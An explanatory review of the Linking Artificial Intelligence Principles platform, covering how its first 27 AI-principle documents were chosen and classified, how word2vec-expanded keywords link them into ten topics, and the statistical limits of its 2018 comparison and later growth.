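# How the Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles platform collects, links and compares AI principles

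## What the platform is and how its first 27 documents were chosen

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is a public website that collects statements of AI principles and lets readers compare them. Three researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it. LAIP is also the name of the research project behind the site. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) described the site and its first 27 documents, which came from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. The founders call each document a proposal.

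### AI principles and the rush to write them

*Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (hhilligoss, 2019), written for Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, defined AI principles as "guidelines for how AI should be built and used". They are not law, and most are general. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes them as high-level principles, values and tenets. An engineer could agree with the following two examples from the LAIP collection and still not know what to do differently. The 2017 principles of IEEE, the engineers' association, include the rule that autonomous and intelligent systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". The Montreal Declaration, from the University of Montreal, recommends promoting the well-being of "all sentient creatures".

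Few such statements existed before 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for them until April 2019 and found 84, of which 88% came out after 2016. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 117 from 2015 to 2020, and technology companies published the most in 2018. By then, many articles in the press and the scientific literature raised worries about lost jobs, biased decisions, malicious use and systems for which nobody would be accountable. Governments and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, often told to draft policy documents, and companies that relied on AI wrote their own statements.

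Worry about harm was probably not the only reason for issuing AI principles. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 AI ethics documents and proposed six motives for writing one. An issuer may want to do good, gain an economic or political advantage, change its own organisation, or influence others, for instance by adopting voluntary rules before a legislature imposes stricter ones. It may also want to look responsible or look like a leader, whether or not it is. India's 2018 national strategy shows the wish to lead fairly openly. It lists the governments that had already published AI policies and concludes that India should "take the plunge". Schiff and colleagues had no systematic method for telling real motives from stated ones, so the six motives are only possibilities, and the paper does not show how common each one was.

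### Who built LAIP, and what for

Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu worked at the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing. Zeng also had posts at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and at the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) lists Zeng as the project's investigator and says Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, a Chinese statement from 2019. The founders acknowledge Chinese state funding, of an unstated amount, from a research centre for new-generation AI under the Ministry of Science and Technology, through a project on "Key issues of Social Ethics for Artificial Intelligence".

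*SafeAI 2019*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists the paper among the short poster papers at SafeAI, an AI safety workshop that CSER co-organised. The workshop took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as part of a leading AI conference, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019).

By late 2018 there were dozens of sets of AI principles. Zeng and colleagues held that none was complete, and they argued for linking the proposals and combining them into one comprehensive framework instead of picking the best one and adopting it as it stood. The project's web page, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, gives the aim as finding out how far the proposals "share common values, differ and complete each other". In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides for the German Ethics Council, Zeng (2020) wrote that the proposals should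 complete each other and not compete.

The founders designed the website to let users compare proposals side by side, because one proposal may raise a question that another leaves out. Users can compare them by keyword, by paragraph and by topic, with ten broad topics in the 2018 version. IBM's 2017 principles, for example, rest on the view that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", so IBM concentrates on machines that augment human intelligence. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), a professional body, published guidelines in the same year that require an AI to follow JSAI's ethical rules itself if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society. Someone who read only IBM's principles would miss the question of how such an AI should behave.

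The founders also had their own view of where AI should go. One of the 27 proposals is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, and the web address the paper gives for it is on the same host as Zeng's personal page. Zeng's 2020 slides present "Harmonious AI" as one school of thought among several, while the 2018 paper recommends that future principles move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design. Zeng and colleagues do not mention any connection to the proposal. Including it broke none of their rules, but the people comparing the texts were probably close to the people who wrote this one.

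### The selection rules of 2018

Zeng and colleagues collected only principles for the general governance of AI, and they counted guidelines, codes and initiatives as principles. A typical proposal lists its points item by item and is meant to express its issuer's values and attitudes about how people should understand, develop and use AI. The founders left out technically detailed discussions, including standards for particular techniques, and "traditional principles on robotics".

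They name no document that these rules excluded, but the longer list by Jobin and colleagues suggests some candidates. LAIP does not have the oldest entry on that list, the *Principles of robotics* that a British research council published in 2011. Jobin and colleagues accepted texts about robots that treated AI as part of robotics. LAIP also lacks the American Medical Association's policy on AI in health care and the German ethics commission's rules for automated driving, presumably because each deals with a single field.

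LAIP has no sharp boundary for what it includes. One of its documents, a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, covers only the transparency and accountability of algorithms. LAIP also includes three rules from a *New York Times* opinion article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and ten from a *Slate* essay by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jobin and colleagues would have excluded both texts, because they left out journalistic articles and individual authors. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) leaves out corporate policies, with some exceptions, and includes only guidelines that had proved relevant in international debate. LAIP has no such test of influence, and it gives a statement by Sage, a business software firm, the same weight as Google's.

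For the comparison, the founders extracted only the text of each chosen proposal that directly related to the issuer's points, usually the titles of the principles. Where a title was unclear on its own, they added enough comments from the original to make it clear.

This matters most for long documents. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, published a 183-page report on AI in 2018. LAIP lists only its "AI Code", a set of five overarching principles on page 125. There is a good reason to cut in this way, since a report of that size touches on nearly everything and would mention far more subjects than a one-page company list. But a subject the Lords discussed at length elsewhere in the report does not count unless it also appears in the extract. The founders also set no limit on how much comment to add. An issuer with clear headings could end up with a shorter extract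 than one with cryptic headings, and because LAIP's software searches for words, a shorter extract has fewer chances to match.

### Three issuer types

In 2018, the founders grouped the 27 proposals by the kind of body that issued them. Grouping by country or region came later. The years below are the ones the founders cite.

| Issuer type | Number | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 13 | Asilomar AI Principles (2017); IEEE general principles (2017); ACM principles on algorithms (2017); JSAI guidelines (2017); Montreal Declaration (2017); Stanford Human-Centered AI Initiative, three ideas (2018); Etzioni's three rules (2017); Harmonious AI Principles (2018); The Public Voice, Universal Guidelines (2018); The Future Society (2017); Partnership on AI, tenets (2016); UNI Global Union (2017); Information Technology Industry Council (2017)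 |
| Governments | 4 | Japan's communications ministry, research and development principles (2017) and draft utilization principles (2018); House of Lords AI Code (2018); European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018) |
| Industry | 10 | DeepMind (2017); OpenAI Charter (2018); Google (2018); Microsoft (2018); Nadella's ten rules (2016); IBM (2017 and 2018); Sage (2017); SAP (2018); Sony (2018) |

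Some organizations took judgment to classify. Zeng and colleagues put OpenAI under industry but added a footnote that it called itself "a non-profit AI research company". Jobin and colleagues classed it as a non-profit. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is in LAIP's first group with universities and a federation of trade unions, though it is a trade association that speaks for technology companies. Jobin and colleagues called ITI a "private sector alliance" and gave the Partnership on AI the same label. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* excludes corporate policies but names both organizations as exceptions.

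If OpenAI and ITI swapped groups, the totals would stay at 13 and 10, but any average for either group would be calculated from different texts. Moving the Partnership on AI to industry as well would make the totals 12 and 11. The current classifications aren't exactly mistakes, since a trade association can be a non-profit and a non-profit can build commercial technology. But a finding such as "companies mention this topic more than non-profits do" depends partly on how three or four documents were classified.

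IBM, Microsoft and the Japanese ministry each have two entries, which adds to the difficulty. The 27 proposals therefore come from 24 issuers, and the ten industry texts come from eight companies.

The government group is affected most. Japan's communications ministry supplied two of its four texts, and the others came from a British parliamentary committee and a European advisory group. The ministry is the only government department among the three. Because each text makes up a quarter of the group's average, a pattern that seems typical of governments may be particular to the Japanese ministry.

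Governments were writing far more of these documents than their share of LAIP suggests. Of the 88 documents that Schiff and colleagues examined, 50 came from the public sector, 20 from companies and 18 from NGOs. That set is not quite comparable with LAIP's, because it runs to July 2019 and contains many national strategies that discuss ethics only in part, which LAIP's rule about itemised principles would tend to exclude. In the list by Jobin and colleagues, which is more like LAIP's, government agencies and intergovernmental bodies issued 26 of the 84 documents, or 31%, compared with 15% in LAIP.

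### How the founders searched

Zeng and colleagues describe their search only by saying that they "collected 27 proposals of AI principles to date". They do not give search terms, languages, a closing date or a list of rejected candidates. A short poster paper leaves little room for these details, but without them readers cannot tell whether the founders rejected a document that is not among the 27 or never saw it.

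Jobin and colleagues, for example, stated their procedure. They began with four web pages that listed AI ethics documents, which yielded 27 eligible texts after they removed duplicates. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", while logged out and with cookies cleared. They checked up to 200 results for each phrase and added 28 texts. They found 17 more through the reference lists of these texts, and the last 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019.

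Their list shows some of LAIP's gaps. Deutsche Telekom published AI guidelines in May 2018. In June, the G7 leaders issued a common vision for AI, and Singapore's data protection commission issued a discussion paper with principles for responsible AI. All three came out months before the newest proposal in LAIP, The Public Voice's guidelines of 23 October 2018. The Spanish telephone company Telefónica followed a week after those guidelines. None of the four is among LAIP's 27 documents. At least the two company statements seem to fit the selection rules, and the G7 and Singapore texts would have raised the government group from four to six.

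Jobin and colleagues also missed the Harmonious AI Principles and the Japanese ministry's draft utilization principles, both of which LAIP found. But they state that they read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and warn that their results may lean towards English, so readers know to look for missing documents in Chinese or Japanese.

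## How keywords and topics link one document to another

The 27 proposals often discuss the same subject in different words. One issuer may ask for "explainable" systems and another for "intelligible" ones, so a search for either word would miss the other's proposal. Zeng and colleagues therefore sorted words into topics, so that two proposals can match on a topic without sharing a term.

### Ten topics and 57 keywords

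The founders chose 57 keywords by hand and sorted them into ten topics. They do not say how they arrived at either list.

| Topic | Keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 11 | well-being, dignity, human right, education |
| Collaboration | 4 | partnership, cooperation, dialogue |
| Share | 5 | equal, equity, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | justice, bias, discrimination |
| Transparency | 7 | explainable, audit, opaque |
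| Privacy | 7 | personal information, informed, notice and consent |
| Security | 5 | cybersecurity, hacks, confidential |
| Safety | 8 | test, verification, human control |
| Accountability | 2 | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | 3 | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, would be far better than people at nearly all of it. Zeng and colleagues define neither term and treat both as matters for long-term planning. Their hand-picked keywords for this topic include neither "ASI" nor the full phrase "artificial general intelligence". The label "share" is about who gets the benefits of AI, judging by keywords such as "equity" and "inequality".

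Some topics are easier to match than others because they have more keywords. Before any expansion, humanity has eleven keywords and accountability has only two. An issuer who wrote that companies must "answer for" their systems would be discussing accountability without using either keyword. Other keywords are so common that they probably match too often. "Test", "informed" and "education" appear in many sentences that have little to do with safety, privacy or humanity.

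The list of topics changed over time. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) identified recurring themes in the project's keywords, including sustainability and long-term responsibility, neither of which was a topic in 2018.

### Finding related words

Hand-picked keywords still miss variants, so the founders extended the lists using Google's *word2vec*, a tool that turns each word into a list of numbers called a vector. They chose a ready-made set of vectors built from about 100 billion words of news, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

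The numbers come from a prediction task. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which the software goes through the text one word at a time and adjusts that word's numbers so that they predict the neighbouring words better. The software is given no definitions, but two words that tend to have the same neighbours, such as the names of two countries, end up with similar numbers.

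To measure how similar two vectors are, the founders used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the vectors point in closer to the same direction.

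Suppose "fairness" is (2, 1, 2) and "fair" is (1, 2, 2), using invented vectors of three numbers instead of 300. Then a · b is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has a length of √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. An unrelated word with the vector (1, 0, −1) would score 0 against "fairness", because 2×1 + 1×0 + 2×(−1) = 0.

For each keyword, the founders generated a list of other words ranked by this score. Google's example list for "france" has ten words, starting with Spain (0.68), Belgium (0.67) and the Netherlands (0.65) and ending with Germany (0.56) and Catalonia (0.53). All ten are places, but none is another word for France. Two words with a high score appear in similar contexts, but they may not have the same meaning.

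So a person has to decide where to cut the list. The founders read down from the top until they reached a word whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's, then dropped everything with a lower score. Someone who wanted only countries would cut the France list at Catalonia. Two people could stop at different words, and one stray word near the top removes every good candidate below it. "Share" seems at risk of this, since in financial news it usually means a piece of a company. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many people judged the lists or where each list ended.

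They published two of the expanded lists. The list for "collaboration" gained "collaborations", "collaborative", "collaboratively", "collaborate", "collaborates" and "collaborating", and the list for "fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". All of these are forms of the keyword itself, so the examples don't show whether word2vec also found different words for the same thing, such as "teamwork". A much simpler program that ignores word endings would have caught every addition to "collaboration".

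The founders then added some phrases with similar meanings, without saying which ones or how they found them. Phrases are harder for this kind of software because their meaning may not follow from their parts. Mikolov and colleagues point out that the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" do not easily combine into that of "Air Canada". They therefore look for words that often occur together but seldom in other contexts, and treat each such group as a single word. Google's set contains phrases made in this way, but "notice and consent" may well be too rare in the news to be one of them, so a person may have had to supply the variants of such keywords.

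### Matching two principles

After this, the matching is literal. If any keyword or extended keyword appears anywhere in a proposal's extract, LAIP counts the proposal as covering that topic. Take two invented principles:

- "AI systems must treat every applicant in a fair way."
- "Companies should test hiring software for bias before release."

The principles about applicants and hiring have no important word in common, but the software correctly puts both under fairness. The applicant principle contains "fair", an extended keyword of "fairness", and the hiring principle contains "bias", which the founders put under the same topic by hand. The software also puts the hiring principle under safety because "test" is a safety keyword, though not every reader would agree with that.

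The software can also miss a principle. Another invented example, "Nobody should lose a loan because of where they were born", is clearly about discrimination but contains none of the published keywords for fairness.

Zeng and colleagues report that the extended keywords significantly increased the number of topics found, and they conclude that the analysis became more accurate. More matches are an improvement only if they are correct, and Zeng and colleagues do not report that human readers checked them.

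### What users can search and how LAIP stores the links

Besides comparing proposals, visitors to the site can search for a keyword and get a list of passages. The founders call the keyword search "semantic", so a search for "fairness" presumably also finds a principle that uses only the word "unfair". Paragraph search lists principles similar in meaning to a given paragraph, which could help someone drafting a principle see how others have put the same idea.

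Zeng and colleagues do not explain how LAIP computes the similarity of two paragraphs, either on the project's web page or in the 2018 paper. LAIP might average the vectors of the words in each paragraph. In Google's example, the average of the vectors for "Chinese" and "river" is closest to the vector for "Yangtze River", with a similarity of 0.67. But averaging ignores word order, so "Humans should control AI" and "AI should control humans" would have identical averages.

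LAIP represents its links in RDF and OWL, two standard formats for data on the web. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, breaks information into statements made up of a subject, a relationship and an object. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, gives the example of Bob, who "is a friend of" Alice. The founders give no sample of LAIP's own statements, but the two invented principles could become "applicant principle, mentions, fairness" and "hiring principle, mentions, fairness". Because both statements have the same object, a program can get from one principle to the other through fairness.

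RDF usually identifies each thing by a name that looks like a web address, so other databases can refer to the same principle or topic. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds ways to describe the categories themselves, for instance by stating that nothing can be both a proposal and a topic. Neither format checks whether a match is right, so if the software put a principle under the wrong topic, RDF would record that link like any other.

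### "Race", "self-improvement" and "transparency"

Zeng and colleagues discuss several ambiguous words, including "race". The Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list from the Future of Life Institute, use it for an arms race between researchers or nations, which Zeng and colleagues classify under collaboration. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, mentions race alongside gender and sexual orientation, a meaning that belongs under fairness.

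Word2vec cannot separate the two because it has a single vector for "race", which blends every use of the word in the news, including elections and horse racing. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, call this the "meaning conflation deficiency". In one of their examples, "mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device, so giving it a single vector brings the vectors for the unrelated words "rat" and "screen" closer together.

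Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar survey methods that give each meaning of a word its own vector, and describe software that picks the right meaning from the surrounding words. Separate vectors would not be enough for LAIP, because it uses vectors only to build the word lists. When the software searches a proposal for those words, it ignores the context, so "race" would count towards the same topic wherever it appeared. Listing "arms race" under collaboration instead of "race" would solve part of the problem, but then the union's use of "race" would match nothing.

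"Self-improvement" is difficult for another reason. The Asilomar AI Principles urge caution about advanced AI systems that improve themselves, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks AI researchers to improve themselves. The word means much the same in both texts, so to tell the two uses apart, the software would have to identify who or what is doing the improving.

An issuer that calls for "transparency" may want to see how a system reaches decisions to check that they are fair, or to keep the system safe and under control. The Asilomar AI Principles have separate entries for "Judicial Transparency" and "Failure Transparency", but Zeng and colleagues found that other issuers usually seem to mean one kind or mix them up. LAIP puts all these passages under transparency. Software that read the context could separate some of them, but not those where the issuer gave no reason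 for wanting transparency. The founders attribute the overlap partly to real connections between the topics, which seems reasonable.

### Why a match does not show agreement

LAIP counts "unfair" in the same way as "fair". The hand-picked keywords already include opposites, such as "opaque" under transparency and "inequality" under share. This makes sense for finding a subject, because a rule against unfair treatment is about fairness, and the software could miss it without "unfair" on the list.

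Opposites would probably have got onto the lists anyway, because they tend to appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the neighbouring words are the same. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) measured how well word vectors distinguish opposites from synonyms, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For adjectives, ordinary vectors, the type LAIP used, scored 0.64, while vectors that also used lists of synonyms and opposites scored 0.90.

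A keyword match can reveal little about what a document recommends. The IEEE principles, for example, recommend that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should not have "rights and privileges equal to human rights". This contains "equal", a keyword for share, and "human right", a keyword for humanity. A document demanding equal rights for AI could match the same two topics. The IEEE sentence also requires "human judgment and control", but does not contain the safety keyword "human control" because two other words separate "human" and "control".

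A newer model that turns whole sentences into vectors would not necessarily do better. According to *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026), such models give similar vectors to the claim that virtue ethics emphasizes rules and to its denial. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well three models find arguments for or against a given claim. Of the arguments the best model retrieved, 39.7% were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Extra training reduced this to 2%, but on another set of arguments the same training raised the share that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

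## What the first comparison found and how far it can be trusted

Zeng and colleagues gave each of the 27 proposals a score called topic coverage, the percentage of the ten topics that the proposal mentions at least once:

topic coverage = (topics mentioned / 10) × 100%

The guidelines of SAP, a German software company, match seven of the ten topics, all but share, accountability and AGI/ASI, so their topic coverage is 70%. A proposal that used "fair" once would score the same on fairness as one with half its text about biased hiring.

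### The grid and the rankings

The 2018 paper presents the results in three ways. The first is a grid of the proposals and the ten topics, coloured by how often the words appear. The founders drew it once with only the hand-picked keywords and again with the extended lists. They also ranked the proposals by topics and by keywords, and compared how often, on average, the three issuer types mention each topic.

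One proposal mentioned all ten topics. A proposal can mention a topic without saying much about it, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the founders' view that no proposal is complete. When Zeng used narrower topics in 2020, no proposal covered more than 70% of them.

The two rankings mostly agree. Eight of the ten proposals that ranked highest on keywords were also in the top ten on topics. SAP was an exception, ranking 10th on keywords but joint 14th on topics. The founders say this is because SAP discussed collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety extensively. The uneven keyword lists probably contributed too, because the three topics SAP missed make up 30% of the topic score but only about 18% of the hand-picked keywords (10 of 57).

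The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight topics, which put them joint seventh, but ranked 16th on keywords because they did not go into much detail. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list from Zeng's own research centre, names Zeng as their author. Their keyword rank hardly suggests that the founders picked keywords to favour them, but someone who has written a set of AI principles will probably think the same subjects important when choosing topics for a comparison.

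The exact ranks don't mean much. The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight topics and SAP's guidelines covered seven, so one topic, and possibly one word, separates joint seventh place from joint 14th.

### Differences between issuer types

Companies mentioned collaboration more, and privacy and security less, than the other issuer types did. Governments mentioned security more, and they mentioned accountability less than the group of universities and non-profits.

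Zeng and colleagues guess that companies bring up collaboration because they can benefit from it and may have a less collaborative atmosphere than universities. They also guess that companies avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive issues for them. Guesses like these could explain almost any result. If companies had mentioned privacy a lot and collaboration very little, one could say that they talk about privacy because people worry about it, and avoid collaboration because they are bad at it.

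The founders don't explain the governments' results. Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, suggests that accountability may be a sensitive topic for governments. LAIP's word lists could also explain the results. Jobin and colleagues count "liability" under this theme, but it isn't among LAIP's hand-picked keywords. A government text about who is legally liable for an AI system could score nothing in LAIP, unless the unpublished extended list includes the word.

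### Four government documents and thirty possible tests

The founders used t-tests to check whether the differences might be due to chance. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with how much individual documents vary. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups did not really differ. The founders put an asterisk next to results with a p-value below 0.05.

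With ten topics and three pairs of issuer types to compare, there are 30 possible tests. If the issuer types did not differ, an average of 1.5 tests (30 × 0.05) would still be significant at the 0.05 level. The chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, if the tests are independent. They are not fully independent, since each issuer type appears in two of the three pairs, but false positives are still a problem. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here to about 0.0017. Zeng and colleagues report no correction and no exact p-values, so readers cannot apply the correction themselves.

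The small size of the government group adds to the problem, because four more mentions of accountability in one government text would raise that group's average by 1, while the same change to one of the 13 texts from universities and non-profits would raise their average by only about 0.3. A t-test also assumes that the documents are independent, which is doubtful for the two from the Japanese ministry.

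Length could also matter, and the founders do not say whether they adjusted for it. In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff lists Microsoft's principles at 75 words and the Information Technology Industry Council's at 2,272. LAIP's extracts may be closer to each other in length than the full documents are.

The preprint also shows how much can depend on the classification of a few documents. Hagendorff counted how many ethical issues each guideline covers and found an average of 9.1 for industry and 10.5 for science. But the industry group includes two very long IEEE documents, which cover 14 and 18 issues. LAIP groups IEEE with universities and non-profits. If Hagendorff had put the two documents with science, the averages would have been 6.8 for industry and 11.6 for science, and the gap would have been 4.8 issues instead of 1.4.

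Issuer types probably differ in some ways. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, examined 112 documents from 25 countries and found meaningful differences between public bodies, companies and NGOs. That makes LAIP's general finding more believable, but it doesn't confirm any particular difference. The 2018 results describe these 27 texts and are weak evidence about companies or governments in general.

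### The founders' three recommendations

Zeng and colleagues warn that low coverage "may not reflect lacking of considerations on certain topics" and may only show a different emphasis. Yet they conclude that many AI companies have not taken safety seriously, and recommend that industry and academia give it more attention.

The warning is sound, but the conclusion does not account for it. Counting words cannot show which companies act on safety, because one company may test its products carefully without mentioning this in a one-page statement, while another may promise safety and do very little about it.

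The conclusion is doubtful even as a claim about what companies write. The founders themselves say that SAP discusses safety extensively. In Dotan's reading of their chart, safety is among the five most prominent topics in company texts but not among the top three in government texts, although the founders praise governments for recognising its importance. Dotan ranks the topics within each group, so governments could still mention safety more often than companies do, but the founders report no such difference when they compare the issuer types.

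They also recommend long-term planning for AGI and ASI, because most of the 27 proposals do not cover them. This recommendation has better support, since it relies on a claim about what the documents contain, and an issuer would find it hard to discuss AGI at length without naming it. Dotan reads the chart as showing that companies mention AGI much more than the other groups do. The OpenAI Charter, whose main subject is AGI, could account for much of that difference, and OpenAI was one of the issuers that were hard to classify.

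The last recommendation is for "harmonious" principles, which would consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The coverage scores cannot support this because LAIP did not measure whether proposals discuss harmony between people and AI. None of the ten topics is about it, although the keywords for humanity include "human-centered" and "human-friendly". The recommendation is an ethical view that Zeng had already published.

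### What human readers found

Other researchers have compared AI principles by hand coding, in which people read the passages and sort them into themes. A reader can recognise an idea expressed in unfamiliar words and notice when a keyword has nothing to do with the topic.

For the study by Jobin and colleagues, one researcher first attached 3,457 labels to passages in 84 documents. Of these labels, 1,180 were about ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these 1,180 into 13 categories, which the team merged into 11 themes. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), found eight themes in 36 documents. An earlier draft of their project, which hhilligoss described, had found the same eight in 32 documents. The published version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* covers 22 guidelines, one more than the preprint.

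The percentages below, which Dotan collected, show how many of the documents in each review contain a theme.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | *The Ethics of AI Ethics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |
| Safety and security | part of non-maleficence (71%) | 81% | 73% |

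All three reviews found fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy in more than half of their documents. LAIP's hand-picked topics include all four, so the selection was at least not unusual. But the share of documents that included privacy varied widely, from 56% to 97%. The reviews chose different documents and had different rules for what counted.

Hagendorff, for instance, marked an issue as present only if a guideline explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph, except where the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions, whereas one word is enough for LAIP. This may partly explain why the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* reports that no guideline discusses malevolent AGI or existential threats, while LAIP has a topic for AGI and ASI, although both collections include the Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter. Human readers also make questionable judgments,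 and Hagendorff's claim is hard to reconcile with Asilomar's warning about AI systems that improve themselves.

Results also depend on how researchers divide the themes. Jobin and colleagues group safety, security and words such as "precaution" and "prevention" under non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm. LAIP found that companies say little about security, but a combined theme like this could hide that finding if the same companies wrote a lot about safety. Jobin and colleagues also put equality and equity under justice and fairness, while LAIP splits them between fairness and share.

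SAP's coverage, for example, would change with how the topics are divided, even if its guidelines stayed the same. SAP covered seven of the ten topics, or 70%. Merging safety and security, both of which it covered, would lower its coverage to six of nine, or 67%. Merging fairness, which it covered, with share, which it did not, would instead raise its coverage to seven of nine, or 78%.

Hand coding can also reveal disagreement within a theme. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from private companies. On responsibility, some documents name developers as responsible for an AI system, and others name institutions or the industry. The documents also differ on whether an AI could be held accountable as a person is. LAIP could count the different positions within each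 theme as the same match.

### Whether the proposals can complete each other

Dotan compared five overviews of AI principles, including LAIP and the three hand-coded reviews, and argues that such work is unlikely to yield one core set. Each team chose its own documents and method and arrived at a different list of themes. Anyone looking for the themes that all the lists share would still have to decide which lists to include and how to match their categories, and another team could decide differently and get a different core set.

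The reviews overlap a good deal, as the table shows, so a few themes would probably appear on almost any list. This overlap does not refute Dotan's argument that no single list is likely to be uniquely correct.

Dotan also argues that even if researchers found a core set of principles, it would be risky for everyone to adopt it. Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, and the people whom AI systems affect probably had little say in them. In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, women made up 37.1% of the guidelines' named authors. A core set would therefore turn the preferences of a small elite into rules for everyone else, and could worsen existing power imbalances.

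This criticism only partly applies to LAIP, because its founders want to combine the proposals, including their unusual ideas, instead of reducing them to what they share. If no single list is correct, linking many lists makes more sense than choosing one.

But someone still has to choose the categories for a comprehensive framework, as the founders chose their ten topics. Linking also cannot supply views missing from the collection. Adding a tenth company statement to nine similar ones does little to represent the views of people who had no part in writing any of them.

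Some proposals may conflict rather than complete each other. Jobin and colleagues point out that calls for larger, more diverse datasets to reduce bias are hard to reconcile with calls to give people more control over their data. Some documents state that harm must be avoided whatever the benefits, while others allow risks to be weighed against benefits. LAIP can show both positions side by side, but anyone combining them into one framework has to decide which takes priority.

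## How the collection grew and was used from 2019 to 2026

LAIP aims to let proposals complete each other, so it has to keep adding new ones. It had 27 in December 2018, and in May 2025 Younas put the number at over 100. The project's own descriptions don't give yearly counts, so readers have to piece together the growth from figures that different people gave for different purposes.

### Four counts of the collection

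By June 2019, outsiders were already referring readers to the site. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) recommended it for "a full list" of statements on AI principles. That description probably overstated the site's coverage, since the founders had missed several statements six months earlier.

Zeng's slides for the German Ethics Council give the next figure, "at least 76" proposals worldwide by the end of October 2020, along with LAIP's web address. Zeng seems more likely to have meant the proposals in the collection than all those in the world, because the AI Index counted 117 such documents from 2015 to 2020.

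Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) found 90 documents in LAIP for their preprint *Worldwide AI Ethics*, dated 27 June 2022. The version published in October 2023 (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) repeats the number, but the count describes LAIP in mid-2022 or earlier.

Younas's figure may also be older than the paper, because the reference list gives 30 May 2024 as the date of the visit to the site. Younas and Zeng (2024), in *Proposing Central Asian AI ethics principles*, visited it a day later and wrote that more than 100 sets of principles existed globally. Both statements can be true, but "over 100" looks more like a round estimate than a count of LAIP's entries.

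| Date | Number | Source | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 27 | Zeng and colleagues | Proposals in the first comparison |
| End of October 2020 | At least 76 | Zeng | Proposals "world wide" |
| June 2022 or earlier | 90 | Corrêa and colleagues | Documents in LAIP |
| May 2025, possibly May 2024 | Over 100 | Younas | Frameworks in LAIP |

The four sources may have counted different things. IBM had two entries in 2018, for instance, so a count of issuers would be lower than a count of texts. The collection clearly grew, but the rise from 76 to 90 may not mean that exactly 14 documents were added.

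### What the founders added

Younas and Zeng name 76 documents by short labels such as "Google 2018", and cite the LAIP paper and website as their sources. Seven of the labels have dates in 2021 or 2022, so these are not the same 76 proposals that were in the collection in October 2020. The list also seems incomplete, because it lacks four of the original 27: the Harmonious AI Principles, both texts from the Japanese communications ministry and the statement of the European Group on Ethics. Still, it gives a fair idea of what LAIP had added.

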